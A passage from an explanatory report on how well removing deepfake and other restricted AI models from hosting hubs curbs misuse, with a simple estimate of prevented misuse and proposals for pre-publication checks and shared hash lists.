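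Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied a different 4chan board, where people ask others to make such images. They collected 80,366 posts from 27 January to 8 March 2026. They found 4,216 working links to models in the posts and in the guides those posts linked to. Publishers described 1,451 of the models as not safe for work, and 864 of those imitated a particular person.

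Of those 1,451 models, 98.7 percent came through a single archive site. Among the models shared through that site, 63 percent had been deleted at least once by their original hosts but could still be downloaded from other links. The researchers counted only links that worked, so their sample could not include models that had disappeared completely, and the 63 percent is not the survival rate of deleted models.

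The figure is also much higher than the 12 percent that Wang and colleagues found, probably because the two teams sampled differently. Wang's team searched an archive for many kinds of restricted model, while Cui's team looked at models that forum users had shared. Those users have the most reason to post an archive link when the original page is gone.

Neither 4chan study compared the number of fake images before and after the ban, so neither can show whether it reduced abuse. The history of whole-site closures is discouraging. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that many members of Reddit's main deepfake forum moved to MrDeepFakes when Reddit banned the forum in 2018. After MrDeepFakes closed, three other websites recorded more activity in one year than it had in seven, according to *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and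 Platform Shocks* (2026). The paper concludes that pressure changed where and when people took part but not the underlying demand. However, the tools had also become cheaper and easier to use, and activity might have grown faster still if MrDeepFakes had stayed open.

### An estimate of what removal prevents

A simple estimate shows what the effect of a removal depends on:

share of misuse prevented = c × d × (1 − r)

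Here c is the share of relevant downloads that pass through the platform, d is the share of those downloads that removal blocks, and r is the share of blocked users who find an equivalent elsewhere. If c is 0.7, d is 0.5 and r is 0.6 (invented values), removal blocks 35 percent of all relevant downloads, but six in ten of the blocked users find an equivalent elsewhere. Removal therefore prevents 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 14 percent, of the misuse.

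| Change to the example | Misuse prevented |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Every relevant download passes through the platform (c = 1) | 20% |
| Removal catches every download on the platform (d = 1) | 28% |
| No blocked user finds a substitute (r = 0) | 35% |
| Nine in ten blocked users find a substitute (r = 0.9) | 3.5% |

In this example, r matters most. Lowering it by 0.1 prevents another 3.5 percentage points of misuse, compared with 2.8 for raising d by 0.1 and 2 for raising c by 0.1. If r were 0.9, even a platform that caught every download would prevent only 7 percent of misuse.

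The estimate also assumes that every download leads to the same amount of misuse, which is unlikely. Ghosh and colleagues found that 20 percent of the people who posted bounties on Civitai made about half of the requests, and that requests for real people were even more concentrated. If a fifth of blocked users likewise cause half of the misuse and always find a substitute, while half of the others find one, then 60 percent of blocked users still find a substitute, as in the example. But they account for 75 percent of the blocked users' misuse, so removal prevents about 9 percent of misuse instead of 14.

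An average is even less useful for rare and severe harms. If only five criminal groups can do serious damage with a stripped model and all five are willing to search for it, r is close to 1 for those groups, no matter how many curious users give up.

The invented values are hard to replace with real ones. Civitai had 12 to 13 million visitors a month in November 2024, according to Ghosh and colleagues, but visitor numbers don't show its share of relevant downloads. Wang and colleagues report an average of 23,023 downloads per model on the archive and 1,549 on Civitai. Taken literally, those averages would make the archive more than eleven times as busy as Civitai for such models, but the archive may be repeating counts from the original pages.

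### Whether inconvenience deters people

The best evidence that inconvenience deters people comes from piracy. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) cites research in which removing links to pirated works from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent. Determined people could still find pirated copies, but some casual users bought legal ones instead. The paper predicts a similar effect on fake sexual images, because many of their makers are teenagers with little technical skill.

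Medeiros and colleagues' data give this some support. By their count, only 62 of 17,702 requests for someone to make an image received one in reply. They may have missed some replies, but most people who couldn't make an image themselves seem to have gone without, at least on that forum. Many of the guides they studied were offline by the time they submitted their paper. But some users learned to make the images. Of the 172 named users who posted them, 71 had started by only talking or asking, and before posting any images, 40 of those 71 had interacted with someone who taught others.

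The comparison with piracy has a serious weakness. The sales figures measured whether people who couldn't find a pirated film bought a legal copy, but someone who can't find an adapter of an actress may turn to a service that undresses the person in any photograph, which is just as harmful. Medeiros and colleagues identified 54 such commercial apps in Reddit posts. Many need only a photograph and a click, whereas a Civitai user had to choose an adapter and a compatible base model.

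Newer tools also make adapters of particular people less important, because they can make a nude picture or a short video from a single photograph. Cui and colleagues identified 24,105 fake sexual images and videos on the board they studied, and 55.8 percent showed people who weren't celebrities. Deleting celebrity adapters does little to protect a student whose classmate has a photograph of her.

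Some of the restricted models can also still be used with one click. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 of them on two commercial services that run models for their customers. More than a third of these had come from the archive.

Losing Civitai's search and previews probably still deterred some casual users, because the archive restored both only for people who knew it existed. People who used to come across celebrity adapters while browsing Civitai for something else no longer do, and they may never go looking for them. The effect is likely much smaller for people who already want to make such images, because undressing apps are so easy to use.

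Large language models such as GLM-5.3 are harder to move than adapters, because few sites will store and distribute such big files for free. Most people can't run them at home, so closing a hosted version would stop more casual users than deleting the file would.

### Stopping a file before publication

Cui and colleagues conclude that hubs should concentrate on stopping harmful models before publication. If a model would get 1,000 downloads in total, 600 of them in its first month, removing it after a month can block at most 400 downloads, and by then 600 people may have a copy to share. Stopping it at upload blocks all 1,000 and prevents anyone from archiving it. The maker can still post the file on another site, but without the first hub's audience.

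Checks before publication also delay harmless uploads, and they work only if the hub can recognise the problem. They do nothing about older files that serve the same purpose, as Stability AI's experience with its image generators shows. In November 2022 the company released Stable Diffusion 2.0 after filtering adult pictures out of its training data. *Video Deepfake Abuse* counted 186 adult-tagged derivatives of version 2 on Civitai and 37,075 of version 1. People who wanted adult pictures could keep using the older model. Stability AI then seems to have dropped the filter for its 2023 model, SDXL, which had 19,015 such derivatives.

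A hub that bans a whole category of existing files can at least avoid giving archivists advance notice. It could turn off downloads for everyone except each model's uploader before announcing the ban. Uploaders would still have time to retrieve their work, but other people couldn't copy the collection.

### Shared lists of removed files

Wang and colleagues recommend that hubs share the hashes of models they remove. When one hub deleted a model, it would add the hash and the reason to a common list, and the other hubs would check their own files and new uploads against it. 404 Media's reporter did much the same by hand, looking up the models that Civitai had deleted and finding copies on Hugging Face. Hugging Face could have done this for all 50,000 at once if Civitai had sent it the hashes.

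An archivist could get around the list by altering each file slightly, and the hubs would then need lineage tests to find the copies. But the archivists have some reason to leave files unchanged, since their website uses the original hashes to help people find the right model. Hubs would also have to keep the list private, because anyone who obtained it could enter the hashes on the archive's website and get download links.

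Hubs also have different rules, so they would need to agree on what belongs on the list. Models of real people would be a sensible place to start, because Wang and colleagues found that all seven hubs they compared, each with published rules, restrict such models in some way. Each hub should still decide whether a listed file breaks its own rules. Otherwise one moderator's mistake could remove a harmless model from every hub, and its uploader might not know which hub to appeal to.

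The archive that Wang and colleagues studied publishes no content policy and would probably not take part. But about a quarter of the restricted models they found there had copies on Hugging Face. If Hugging Face used the list, it could delete those copies, which would break the archive's links to them and force the archivists to store thousands of files elsewhere. Some copies are also on general file-sharing services, which a list shared only among model hubs would not reach.
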